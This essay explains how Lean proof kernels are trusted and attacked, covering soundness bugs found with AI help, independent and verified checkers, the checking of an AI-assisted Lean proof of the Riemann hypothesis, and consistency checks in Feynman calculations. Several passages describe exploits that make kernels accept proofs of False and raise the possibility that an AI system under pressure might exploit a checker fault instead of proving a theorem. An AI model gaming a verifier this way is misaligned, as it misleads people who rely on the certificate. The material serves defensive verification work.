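Even if experts read all 5,600 lines and agree that they state the right theorem, they still rely on a kernel to check the proof. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel and a second checker that another programmer had written separately both accepted it, because each contained a mistake.

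### What a reader trusts after the kernel says yes

Anyone who believes a theorem because a kernel accepted it assumes that the rules of logic are consistent and that the kernel's code applies them correctly. They also assume that the hardware works and that the compiler and runtime carry out the code as written. The runtime is the supporting code that handles memory and arithmetic while a program runs.

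Consistency matters because a single contradiction would let people prove every statement. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in early set theory by considering the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, which contains itself exactly when it doesn't. As Hales recounts, mathematicians soon had two ways to avoid this contradiction. Zermelo's axioms limit which sets exist, while type theory, on which Lean is based, treats Russell's set as a syntax error.

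Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so logicians compare the consistency of one system with that of another. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's type theory is consistent if and only if a slightly extended form of standard set theory is. The extension adds infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual ways of building sets. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore imply a contradiction in this set theory, which logicians have studied for decades.

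A consistent system can still prove false statements, so this comparison alone does not show that Lean's theorems are as trustworthy as those of set theory. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved that Lean's theory and the extended set theory prove exactly the same statements in the language of second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Collatz conjecture can be stated in this language.

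These results are about the theory on paper, and the software can fail to implement it correctly. Lean's runtime uses a library called GMP for arithmetic with very large numbers. According to Lean's release notes for August 21, 2026, versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean accept a false statement in rare cases. Some of the official Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2.

A user who looks only at Lean's display is trusting even more code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot in which Lean marks a nonsensical proof of the theorem with blue ticks. The bug was in a function for cutting up text, not in the kernel, and the security company found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

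### The Collatz incident

The Collatz procedure starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Starting from 6, repeating this step gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

De Moura (2026) describes the incident in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, the placeholder Lean authors can use for a step they have not proved. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False, the statement that by definition has no proof. The same bug could therefore have been used to "prove" anything, including the Collatz conjecture itself. The developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report and released a patched version of Lean the same day.

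The fault was in the code for inductive types, which people define by listing the ways to build their objects. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Some definitions are nested, as when a tree is made from a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles a nested definition by generating a simpler auxiliary one. Certain arguments could disappear during this step without the kernel ever checking that they were well formed.

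Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the fault, because the software around the kernel checks those arguments first. Kumar's code bypassed that software and sent a definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested blocking this route, but de Moura calls the idea misguided. Someone submitting a malicious proof could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter its memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own.

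The second checker, nanoda, is an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It checked the arguments that Lean's kernel missed. But the copy that accepted Kumar's proof was a week old and, because of an unrelated fault, failed to verify a type's name elsewhere in the proof. Jeremy Chen had already reported that fault, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

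Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer who reviewed the fix, suggested that both faults surfaced at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

### What AI systems found in a month

Lean's developers had fixed another soundness bug (a fault that lets a kernel accept a proof of a false statement) on July 22, in the same month that the Collatz fault was found. Patrick Hulin discovered the July 22 bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. In his August 1 postmortem, de Moura lists six further fixes from that search and says that nanoda caught all the mistakes.

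Lean's notes for the August 10 release class three of the six errors as soundness problems and one as a possible soundness problem. The other two were not known to allow proofs of false statements. Only one error affected people who used the recommended procedure for proofs from untrusted sources, in which Lean exports the proof and a separate process checks it. The others mattered only if untrusted code ran alongside the kernel, and such code could already get around the check in cruder ways.

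Selsam then used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to prove False, which the developers fixed by August 21:

- The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons to save time, but it combined them in a way that made some answers depend on the order of the questions.
- A test for whether something was a proposition answered "no" in some cases where it should have rejected the input as malformed.
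- The runtime counts how many places refer to each object in memory. The counter could overflow, so that the runtime reused memory the kernel still needed. Exploiting this took a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

De Moura published a second postmortem, on the bug hunt, on August 24. By then Lean's release notes listed eight soundness bugs fixed in about a month, all found by people working with AI systems. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that very few such bugs had turned up in the many years before. Most of the eight must have existed before the search began, so the small number of earlier reports was weaker evidence of a sound kernel than it seemed.

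The same search also made the kernel safer, because the developers fixed each fault and added more checks. Breitner describes the wave of discoveries as a short spike. All three of the August faults needed deliberately constructed input, so they pose little threat to mathematicians checking their own work. They matter more when an AI system under pressure to produce a proof could look for a fault instead. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try this in Lean without being asked.

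### Are independent checkers worth having?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz incident. Lean stores each proof as data, called a proof object, while HOL Light and Isabelle normally don't. Paulson's *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) explains the standard argument for proof objects, which is that sceptics can recheck them with a small program of their own.

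In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (July 30, 2026), Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a kernel had missed. He compared proof objects to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere but that turns out not to work when the first car breaks down. He also blamed kernel errors on the design of systems with proof objects, which tend to build features such as inductive types into the kernel. In Isabelle and HOL Light, people derive these features from a few basic axioms, which is tedious but means that a mistake in the derivation cannot create a contradiction.

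In de Moura's view, proof objects make it possible to separate the kernel from everything else. A kernel can check a finished proof in its own process without relying on the software that produced it, and anyone can write another kernel to check the same proof.

The evidence from August goes against Paulson's first argument. One of the faults from Selsam's first search survived export to a separate process, and nanoda caught it. An OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits for the comparison fault, and nanoda rejected both. It was also unaffected by the memory fault because it does not use Lean's runtime. But nanoda accepted the false proof that exploited the proposition test.

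Independent checkers do catch errors that get past the official kernel, though not all of them. People already knew the proofs in these tests were false, so the results show that nanoda would have blocked an attack, but not that it had ever kept mathematicians from believing a false theorem. Some checkers are also less independent of the official kernel than others. Carneiro's checker lean4lean had the Collatz fault too, because its code for inductive types was a port of the kernel's. The Lean developers believe lean4lean did not share the fault in the proposition test.

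Paulson's second argument holds up better. Both the Collatz fault and one that Selsam found soon afterwards were in the code for nested inductive types, so a smaller kernel without that code could not have had either fault. For people whose main concern is soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light, its relative HOL4, or Candle, a version of HOL Light that researchers have proved correct. He acknowledges that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs.

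A system can store proofs and still derive its inductive types from simpler ones. In August, Breitner released lean-inductive-models, a tool that rebuilds any inductive type in Lean from a few basic ones and proves that the rebuilt version follows the right rules. This resembles the laborious work Paulson recommends, and the tool caught both exploits of the comparison fault. HOL Light proofs can also be checked by a second checker, as Adams showed by recording the main Flyspeck argument and replaying it in HOL Zero.

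### Proving a kernel correct

The Lean developers responded by encouraging more checkers. Breitner counts 36 in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection open to submissions. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the version of Lean announced on October 15 comes with four kernels besides the official one. A single command can run them all, along with a copy of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

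Using more checkers makes it harder for a false proof to pass, but it doesn't establish that any one of them is free of mistakes. Carneiro had been working for years on a proof of correctness for lean4lean, a checker written in Lean so that people can prove theorems about its code. In August that proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura says that covering them would have exposed the Collatz fault, and in October he expected the whole proof to be finished within a few months.

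Looking for a quicker route, Breitner asked Claude on July 30 to modify nanoda so that it would justify every step in a simple version of set theory. This would have shown that each proof it accepted was sound, but not that the checker was always right. After a few weeks the modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and Breitner abandoned the approach.

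His next checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that covers every input in advance. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner. The checker can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads, and it executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The proof shows that con-leche is consistent, in the sense that whenever it accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, the collection has a model in set theory. In the model, each type stands for a set, and each object of that type stands for a member of the set. A statement in Lean is a type and its proofs are objects of that type, so a statement with a proof must stand for a set with at least one member. False stands for the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False.

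This rules out programming mistakes that would let con-leche accept a contradiction, provided the set theory behind the model is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable.

Checking the consistency proof with the official kernel is also circular, because if the kernel accepted a flawed proof, con-leche could still contain a fault. This is unlikely to happen by accident, since people had to deliberately construct the exploits for the faults found so far. Anyone still worried can check the proof with nanoda, and a flaw would then have to go undetected by two separately written programs. People also have to read the formal statement of consistency to make sure it is the right statement, as they would for any other theorem.

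Some chains of verified checkers start from a program that people can judge by reading. *A self-verifying theorem prover*, a doctoral thesis, begins with a checker that accepts only the most primitive steps of logic and develops increasingly capable ones up to "Level 11". Lean's official kernel is a much more complicated starting point, but Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler Lean kernels whose specifications would be easier to check.

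The consistency proof also doesn't cover the compiler and runtime used to run con-leche. To guard against bugs in these, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron correctly implements con-leche's checking algorithm. De Moura argues that Lean's compiler or runtime is very unlikely to have the same bug as Rust's, so checking a proof with both programs gives strong protection.

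*FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports memory faults in Rust's core libraries, and *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes another fault that had been in the compiler for more than seven years. Neither account connects these faults to con-ron, but they show that an attacker might not need the same bug in both systems. Kumar's disproof got past two checkers by using a different fault in each, and a malicious proof could in principle do the same to con-leche and con-ron. This would be much harder, because the faults would have to be in the compilers, runtimes or libraries, and one proof would have to trigger both. An accidental error is far less likely to trigger both.

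Con-leche and con-ron depend on the same consistency proof, so using both gives no protection against a mistake in that proof's formal statement. A checker with a separate design, such as nanoda, is more useful for catching such a mistake, even though nobody has proved it correct.

Size is a more immediate problem. De Moura says that the current way of exporting proofs to external kernels does not scale to the largest developments, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines. He wants more compact files, and checkers that can recheck only what has changed. Con-leche was weeks old when mathematicians turned to it to check the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

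## Checking the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians define the zeta function by extending the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to every complex number s except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all its other zeros have real part 1/2 and so lie on one vertical line in the complex plane.

The zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, states a version of the hypothesis in terms of prime counts. If each whole number x had a 1/ln x chance of being prime, there would be about 78,630 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498. According to the hypothesis, the difference between the estimated and actual counts up to any number n is never much larger than √n, which is 1,000 for a million.

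### What Alpöge released

Every year people claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and almost all of them are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. Specialists would normally look for mistakes by reading the paper, but on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the more than 175,000 files contained comments.

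Alpöge wrote in the note that a written version had passed 250,000 pages and was unfit to post. Three days later Alpöge called that figure a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real length was about 60,000 pages. At an hour a page, which is quick for unfamiliar research mathematics, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need 30 years to read it.

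Alpöge had not mastered the whole argument either. He wrote in the note, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the note at length.

Releasing only code did avoid a problem that arose with the Navier–Stokes result, where the Lean proof turned out to differ from the written one. The Riemann hypothesis proof had no written version. As Torres (2026) observes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, people could therefore compare only the formal statement with ordinary mathematics.

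### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had set out on Xena four questions to ask about a Lean proof, particularly one written by AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem as people state it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began checking the proof on the day of its release and posted the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities answered yes to the first three questions, found the proof valid in answer to the fourth, and certified it as correct.

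Experts had dealt with the first question before the proof existed, because Alpöge's code proves a statement that was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe the work behind it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. With the variables renamed and the conditions laid out slightly differently, the statement is:

```
∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 →
  (¬∃ k : ℕ, z = -2 * (k + 1)) → z ≠ 1 → z.re = 1 / 2
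```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number z, and z is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of z is 1/2. The code has k + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. It excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but a Lean function must return a value for every input.

A reader also has to know that `riemannZeta` is the Riemann zeta function. Mathlib contains proofs that it equals the familiar sum wherever the sum converges, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so these proofs serve as sanity checks on the definition. Loeffler and Stoll also report a proof, using the same body of definitions, of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

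Claude also could not have adjusted the definition to make a proof work, because Loeffler and Stoll had already published it in a July 2025 paper.

Alpöge's code also proves four other theorems. One is the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original statement to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function used to study primes in arithmetic progressions. The name is sometimes used for a wider family of functions. Sutherland's checks cover all five theorems, but the communities' certificate mentions only the original hypothesis.

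### Compiling the code and comparing the statements

All 175,187 files compiled without errors on Sutherland's machine by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. By the following afternoon, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained identical copies of the proof.

Lean compiles files even if they contain a `sorry` or an extra axiom, so Sutherland also had Lean list the axioms that the five theorems depended on. The list contained only the three standard ones. Sutherland then compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte by byte, in case someone had tampered with the library that supplied the definitions.

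To answer the third question, members of the community wrote a short "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorems, with `sorry` in place of each proof. Two independently written programs, the purpose-built tool `comparator` and a comparison mode in con-leche, then compared these statements with the ones that Alpöge's code proves.

Identical text can mean different things if a definition has changed, so the programs must also compare every definition that each statement depends on, directly or indirectly. Con-leche processed 51,692 definitions, theorems and other items from the challenge and confirmed all five matches. Another group had prepared the challenge separately, and its exported file was identical to Sutherland's.

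### Checking the proof as data

Compiling a Lean proof runs the author's code, since a proof can include programs that search for the next step. Such a program could in theory delete files or interfere with the checking. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the category of "malicious" code, as a precaution that doesn't imply the author meant harm. It recommends `comparator` for anything that might belong in that category. Nobody had reviewed the 17 million lines, so the recommendation applied to this proof.

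The checkers therefore worked from an export, a 61.6-gigabyte file that lists every definition, theorem and proof as plain data. A checker can read this file without running any of the author's code. Malicious code might still have interfered while Lean was writing the export, but if the file contains a valid proof of the challenge statement, the theorem is true however the file was made.

Nanoda accepted the export after 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads. Con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads to check it. A person would need 30 years to read the written version of the argument. Lean's official kernel had already accepted the compiled files one at a time, but its run on the export was slower because it used a single thread. That run was unfinished when Sutherland last updated the page, at 22:05 UTC. The communities' statement the next day lists the official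 kernel among the programs that had checked the export.

Some of Sutherland's runs did not end in a pass:

- The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined to give a verdict. The proof uses an inductive type of a kind they did not support, in which an object can be built from a function that returns objects of the same type. A newer con-leche supported it and accepted the proof.
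- The bundled lean4lean could not read files from the older version of Lean that Alpöge had used. Sutherland built a copy for that version instead.
- That copy accepted 175,182 files but stopped on the other five, because long calculations in them reached its default step limit. All five passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

None of these is evidence against the proof. A checker that declines has not found a wrong step, and a higher step limit lets a calculation run longer without changing the rules. It would be more worrying if every checker had needed a new version to accept the proof, since a change made to accept one proof could also make the checker accept a mistake. Nanoda's separate design makes such a mistake unlikely.

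Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof. The checkers are ordinary programs, and Sutherland published the logs, the exported files and the commands. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the check without compiling anything. The tool's connection to the company would be a serious weakness if its own report were the only evidence.

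Aaronson thinks that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining faults to prove something false, but he saw no sign of it here and bet that the proof would stand. One of his reasons is that no AI result with a Lean proof had needed to be retracted, while several without one had. That record covers only a short period, and many of the results had few close readers. The separate checkers are better evidence. Besides nanoda, the proof passed checkers that other programmers had written in C# and Java. A false proof would have had to pass all of these and con-leche, whose consistency proof rules out most of the faults that a false proof could exploit.

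### A shorter proof

Volunteers started a project, rh-trim, to examine the code and shorten it. Jay reports that they found the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including large areas of established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. Deleting all the code the theorems don't depend on would remove at most about 8% of the total, and the trimmed version never compiled.

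Rewriting worked far better. On November 25, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a new version of the proof made with colleagues and Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. At a minute a line, a person could read it in seven or eight months instead of 140 years, though compressed code takes longer to follow. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. The compact edition takes an hour or two on a machine with 12 processor cores, if Mathlib is already compiled.

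Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the original proof and then the compact edition. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact edition proves the same five statements from the same three axioms. Six kernels accepted it on November 26, including the bundled versions of con-leche and con-ron that had declined the original.

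The new version is not a fully independent proof, since Sernau's team reworked Alpöge's argument and used the same AI model. It still adds some confidence, because if the original had succeeded only by exploiting an obscure fault somewhere in its 17 million lines, the exploit would have had to survive a rewrite that removed more than 99% of them.

### What the certificate leaves unexplained

On the day of the release, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. All three came from Alpöge, two with collaborators, and relied heavily on AI.

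The most digested proof showed that a fluid without friction can develop a singularity in finite time. It has both a human-readable paper and a Lean version. A similar result for fluids with friction and no outside force ranked second. Its paper is readable and its strategy is clear, but Tao thought it needed more work to become a properly written proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ranked last because it existed only in Lean.

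All three had a formal proof, so Tao ranked them by something that formal checking does not provide. Thomas Tymoczko's complaint that nobody could survey the four colour proof applies even more strongly here. In 1976 mathematicians could follow the general strategy and had to trust a computer with the cases, but the Riemann proof's strategy was buried in the code. Aaronson predicts that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years.

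Mathematicians have reasons besides curiosity to try to understand the proof. AI had already proved in October 2026 that no nontrivial zero lies more than 3/8 from the critical line. Aaronson says this weaker result has most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory. If so, much of the new proof's value may lie in its methods, which mathematicians cannot use elsewhere until they understand them.

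Some of the argument's structure became clear within days. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide from Bartosz Naskręcki's reading project, divides the argument into three steps.

The first step proves a limit on how far certain weighted counts of primes up to x can rise above their expected values. The limit is x raised to a power just above 1/2, and it holds throughout ranges from Y to Y³ᐟ² for arbitrarily large Y.

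The second step shows that a zero to the right of the line would break this limit. For example, a zero with real part 0.6 would make the counts swing above and below their expected values by about x⁰·⁶, which exceeds the limit when x is large.

The last step uses a symmetry of the zeta function. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, each zero s has a partner at 1 − s, on the opposite side of the line. Since none of these zeros are to the right of the line, none can be to the left, so they must all be on it.

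The second and third steps are fairly conventional, and Lean has checked them separately, with the limit from the first step as an assumption. The first step is the difficult one. It chains together about √x theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. When x is a million, the chain has about a thousand links. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that length.

Rubinstein has also been writing a guide to the proof, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The November 22 draft is 265 pages long and covers only the original hypothesis. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen numbered assumptions but does not prove any of them outright. A reader can see how the theorem would follow from them but still has to rely on Lean for the hardest part.

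Another attempt appeared on the same day as Alpöge's, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted it, though he had planned to wait another year. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the proof, found with the help of different AI models, according to Torres.

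Masullo rushed the draft out and said it was far from ready, so problems were to be expected, and they may be repairable. Even so, mathematicians had much better grounds for believing the 17 million lines that nobody had read than the 940 pages that an expert had studied for months. The AI models' objections to the draft also need checking, since a model can misread a correct argument. Formalising the draft would settle whether its argument can be completed.

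## Consistency conditions in multi-loop Feynman calculations

Particle physicists have no kernel to check their long calculations, and their answers rarely come with a certificate, so they rely on consistency conditions, which test a result much as digit sums test a multiplication. Calculations with Feynman diagrams have to meet an unusually large number of these conditions.

One example is the beta function of QCD, which describes how the strength of the strong force changes with energy. Its sign shows that the force gets weaker as the energy rises. Physicists found its one-loop term in 1973 and its five-loop term in 2016. In *Five-loop beta function for gauge theories*, Herzog, Ruijl and colleagues (2025), one of the groups behind the five-loop result, look back on how they calculated and checked it.

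### From diagrams to a number

A program first lists the diagrams. Herzog and colleagues then merged diagrams with the same shape and the same "colour factor", a number that accounts for the different kinds of strong charge. That left 2 diagrams at one loop, 9 at two, 55 at three, 572 at four and 9,414 at five. The number grew by a larger factor with each extra loop.

Next, the Feynman rules turn each diagram into an integral over the momenta flowing around its loops. A complicated diagram expands into many integrals, and a whole calculation can involve millions.

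Physicists use integration by parts to find relations between the integrals, so that they don't have to evaluate every one. *FEYNFACET* (Kang, Vogelsang and Zhang, 2026) gives a small example. Let T₀ be the integral of 1/(u¹⁺ᵋ(1 + u)) from zero to infinity, and T₁ the integral of 1/(uᵋ(1 + u)²) over the same range, with ε between −1 and 0. The function 1/(uᵋ(1 + u)) goes to zero at both ends of the range, so its derivative must integrate to zero. Writing out the derivative gives −εT₀ − T₁ = 0, or T₀ = −T₁/ε, so T₀ can be calculated from T₁ without evaluating a second integral. A program generates huge numbers of such relations and solves them as simultaneous equations, until only a few "master" integrals remain. Physicists evaluate these exactly if they can, and numerically otherwise.

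Many of the integrals are infinite because the loop momenta can be arbitrarily large. Physicists therefore calculate as if spacetime had 4 − 2ε dimensions. This makes the integrals finite, and the infinities appear as terms such as 1/ε, called poles, which grow without limit as ε goes to zero. T₀, for example, grows like −1/ε because T₁ approaches 1. In the last step, renormalisation, physicists absorb the poles into the definitions of quantities such as the charge, and then set ε to zero.

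A missing diagram, a wrong sign, a bug in the reduction or a forgotten subtraction would each change the final number without making it look odd.

### Finding a sign error

The equations of QCD describe gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, with more variables than the physics needs, so many versions of the gluon field describe the same physical situation. Physicists have to choose one before they can calculate, and they label a common family of choices by ξ, the gauge parameter. Choosing ξ is like choosing whether to measure heights in a building from the street or from sea level, which changes the height of every floor but not the distance between two floors. If a physical result still depends on ξ, the calculation contains an error.

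*The five-loop Beta function for a general gauge group and anomalous dimensions* (Luthe, Maier and colleagues, 2017) gives the formulas needed to try this at one loop. The first term of the beta function is a sum of three contributions. Two involve "ghosts", extra fields that cancel the unphysical part of the gluon field. In the table, n is the number of quark types, and the last column shows the effect of giving the ghost field the wrong sign.

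| Contribution | Correct | With the sign error |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost–gluon interaction | 3 − 3ξ | 3 − 3ξ |
| Ghost field | 3 + 3ξ/2 | −3 − 3ξ/2 |
| Gluon field | 5 + 3ξ/2 − 2n/3 | 5 + 3ξ/2 − 2n/3 |
| Sum | 11 − 2n/3 | 5 − 2n/3 − 3ξ |

In the correct column, the terms with ξ cancel. With six types of quark, the sum is 7, and a positive sum means the force weakens at high energy. In the last column, ξ survives. The sum for six quarks would be 1 in the Feynman gauge, where ξ = 0, and −2 in the Landau gauge, where ξ = 1. Whether the force weakens or strengthens would then depend on a bookkeeping choice, which is absurd.

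The check works only if the calculation keeps ξ. A physicist who worked in the Feynman gauge alone would get 1, which has the right sign and would not look wrong. Even with ξ included, the check misses a mistake in a term without ξ. If the 5 in the gluon contribution were a 6, the sum would be 12 − 2n/3, which is wrong but does not depend on ξ.

Keeping ξ also makes the calculation much longer. Herzog and colleagues did the five-loop part in the Feynman gauge only, so they needed another way to check their work. Including just the first power of ξ would have been considerably slower, and including all powers would have been impossible without much better code.

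### Ward identities

They used a Ward identity, one of a family of relations that follow from the same freedom to choose a gauge. In a simple case, one takes a gluon that enters or leaves a collision and replaces its polarisation, the direction in which its field oscillates, with its momentum. A change of gauge can add a multiple of the momentum to the polarisation without affecting any prediction, so after this replacement the diagrams must add up to zero. Usually only the whole sum vanishes, so the identity is a good check for a missing diagram or a wrong sign in one of them.

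The five-loop diagrams describe how a gluon's surroundings affect its motion, and together form a four-by-four table of expressions. Multiplying the table by the gluon's momentum on both sides must give zero, and it did. This check took considerably longer than the calculation itself, which had run for three days on computers with more than 500 processor cores.

Some groups of diagrams satisfy the identity by themselves, such as the one-loop diagrams in which the gluon briefly turns into a quark and an antiquark. If a program counted all of these twice, the total would still be zero, but the beta function would be wrong.

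### Infinities that have to cancel

A prediction for something measurable has to be finite, so every pole must cancel by the end. Kang and colleagues calculate what comes out of collisions between protons, or between a proton and a lepton such as an electron. The poles in their calculation come from loops, from the emission of an extra particle, and from the terms that absorb the remaining infinities into other quantities. If someone leaves out one of these or gives it the wrong factor, a pole will usually remain.

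Poles multiplied by a logarithm of the momentum p, such as ln(p²)/ε, must meet a stricter condition. Renormalisation removes infinities by adding "counterterms", which represent effects at a single point in space. Such effects can depend on momentum only through simple powers such as p², so no counterterm can remove ln(p²)/ε on its own. Two-loop diagrams produce these terms when one loop supplies the pole and the other the logarithm, and the terms must cancel against one-loop diagrams that contain a one-loop counterterm.

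This cancellation also determines part of the answer. In 4 − 2ε dimensions, each loop in a simple case contributes a factor (p²)⁻ᵋ, which is roughly 1 − ε ln(p²). Suppose the most divergent part of the two-loop diagrams is A/ε² times two of these factors, and that of the counterterm diagrams is −B/ε² times one. The logarithmic terms add up to (B − 2A) ln(p²)/ε, which must cancel, so A must equal B/2. The total 1/ε² pole is then (A − B)/ε², or −B/(2ε²). B comes entirely from one-loop results, so physicists know this pole before evaluating any two-loop integrals.

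The check can also expose earlier mistakes. Someone who had found 12 instead of 11 in the first term of the beta function would use a wrong counterterm at two loops, and the logarithms would not cancel.

At five loops, the lower-order results predict every pole except 1/ε. A fault in the general machinery would probably make several of the computed poles disagree with these predictions, so agreement is reassuring. But the five-loop term of the beta function comes from the 1/ε pole, and this check would not detect a mistake that affected only that pole.

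### Known limits and random points

Many new results contain older ones as special cases. The five-loop term of the beta function, for example, is a polynomial in n, the number of quark types. When n is very large, the n⁴ part dominates, and other physicists had already calculated it with a method designed for that limit. *Towards the five-loop Beta function for a general gauge group* (Luthe, Maier et al., 2016) reproduced their result, which confirmed one of the five coefficients. The part without any quarks, which comes from gluons interacting with one another, is negligible in this limit, so the check could not have caught an error in it.

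Symmetries give similar tests. Kang and colleagues swapped two identical gluons in the final state and confirmed that the result did not change. A program that had mixed up the gluons' momenta would probably have failed this test.

Physicists can also compare two expressions by putting in numbers. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, does this in *BootLoops* (2026) with a toolkit that Claude operates. To find an exact formula for an integral, the programs start from a list of functions that could appear in the formula, often with hundreds of unknown coefficients, and fit the coefficients to very precise numerical values. With so many coefficients, a wrong formula might match the values used in the fit. Schwartz therefore accepts a formula only if it agrees to at least 30 digits with a separate numerical evaluation at points not used to find it.

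Thirty integrals with up to four loops have met Schwartz's standard. Fifteen of them were already known, and the results matched all the published formulas, which he used only for the final comparison. Schwartz notes that this is numerical evidence, not a proof. But the chance of 30 digits agreeing by coincidence is negligible, so the more likely error is accurately evaluating the wrong integral. One of the toolkit's programs checks for this by comparing the integrals with the diagram before the reduction starts.

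When the expressions are too large to handle exactly, physicists often test them modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainders after division by that prime. Modulo 7, dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1. Fractions that would grow to hundreds of digits become whole numbers smaller than the prime. A false relation can hold by accident at randomly chosen values of the variables, but this is unlikely if the prime is large.

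In *Agent-guided construction of Feynman integral bases*, Petit Rosàs and Torres Bobadilla (2026) used such tests to let Claude Opus 5.5 search almost unattended for better sets of master integrals. A good set makes the equations for the integrals easier to solve, but no known algorithm always finds one for complicated diagrams. In a two-loop problem with 232 master integrals, the first set gave equations with 23,254 entries that contained unwanted poles. The agent spent eight days proposing replacements while ordinary programs tested each one at a random point. After about 155 accepted changes, no unwanted poles remained.

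A bad proposal could waste computer time but could not pass the test. The agent made one mistake of another kind when it concluded that two groups of integrals could not be put into the desired form. The physicists had to correct it, because the test can check a proposed set of integrals but not a claim that no suitable set exists.

### Two routes to five loops

The strongest evidence that the five-loop beta function is correct is that separate groups calculated it in different ways. One group published the result for QCD. Herzog and colleagues confirmed it and extended it to a family of similar theories, and Luthe and colleagues confirmed the extended version.

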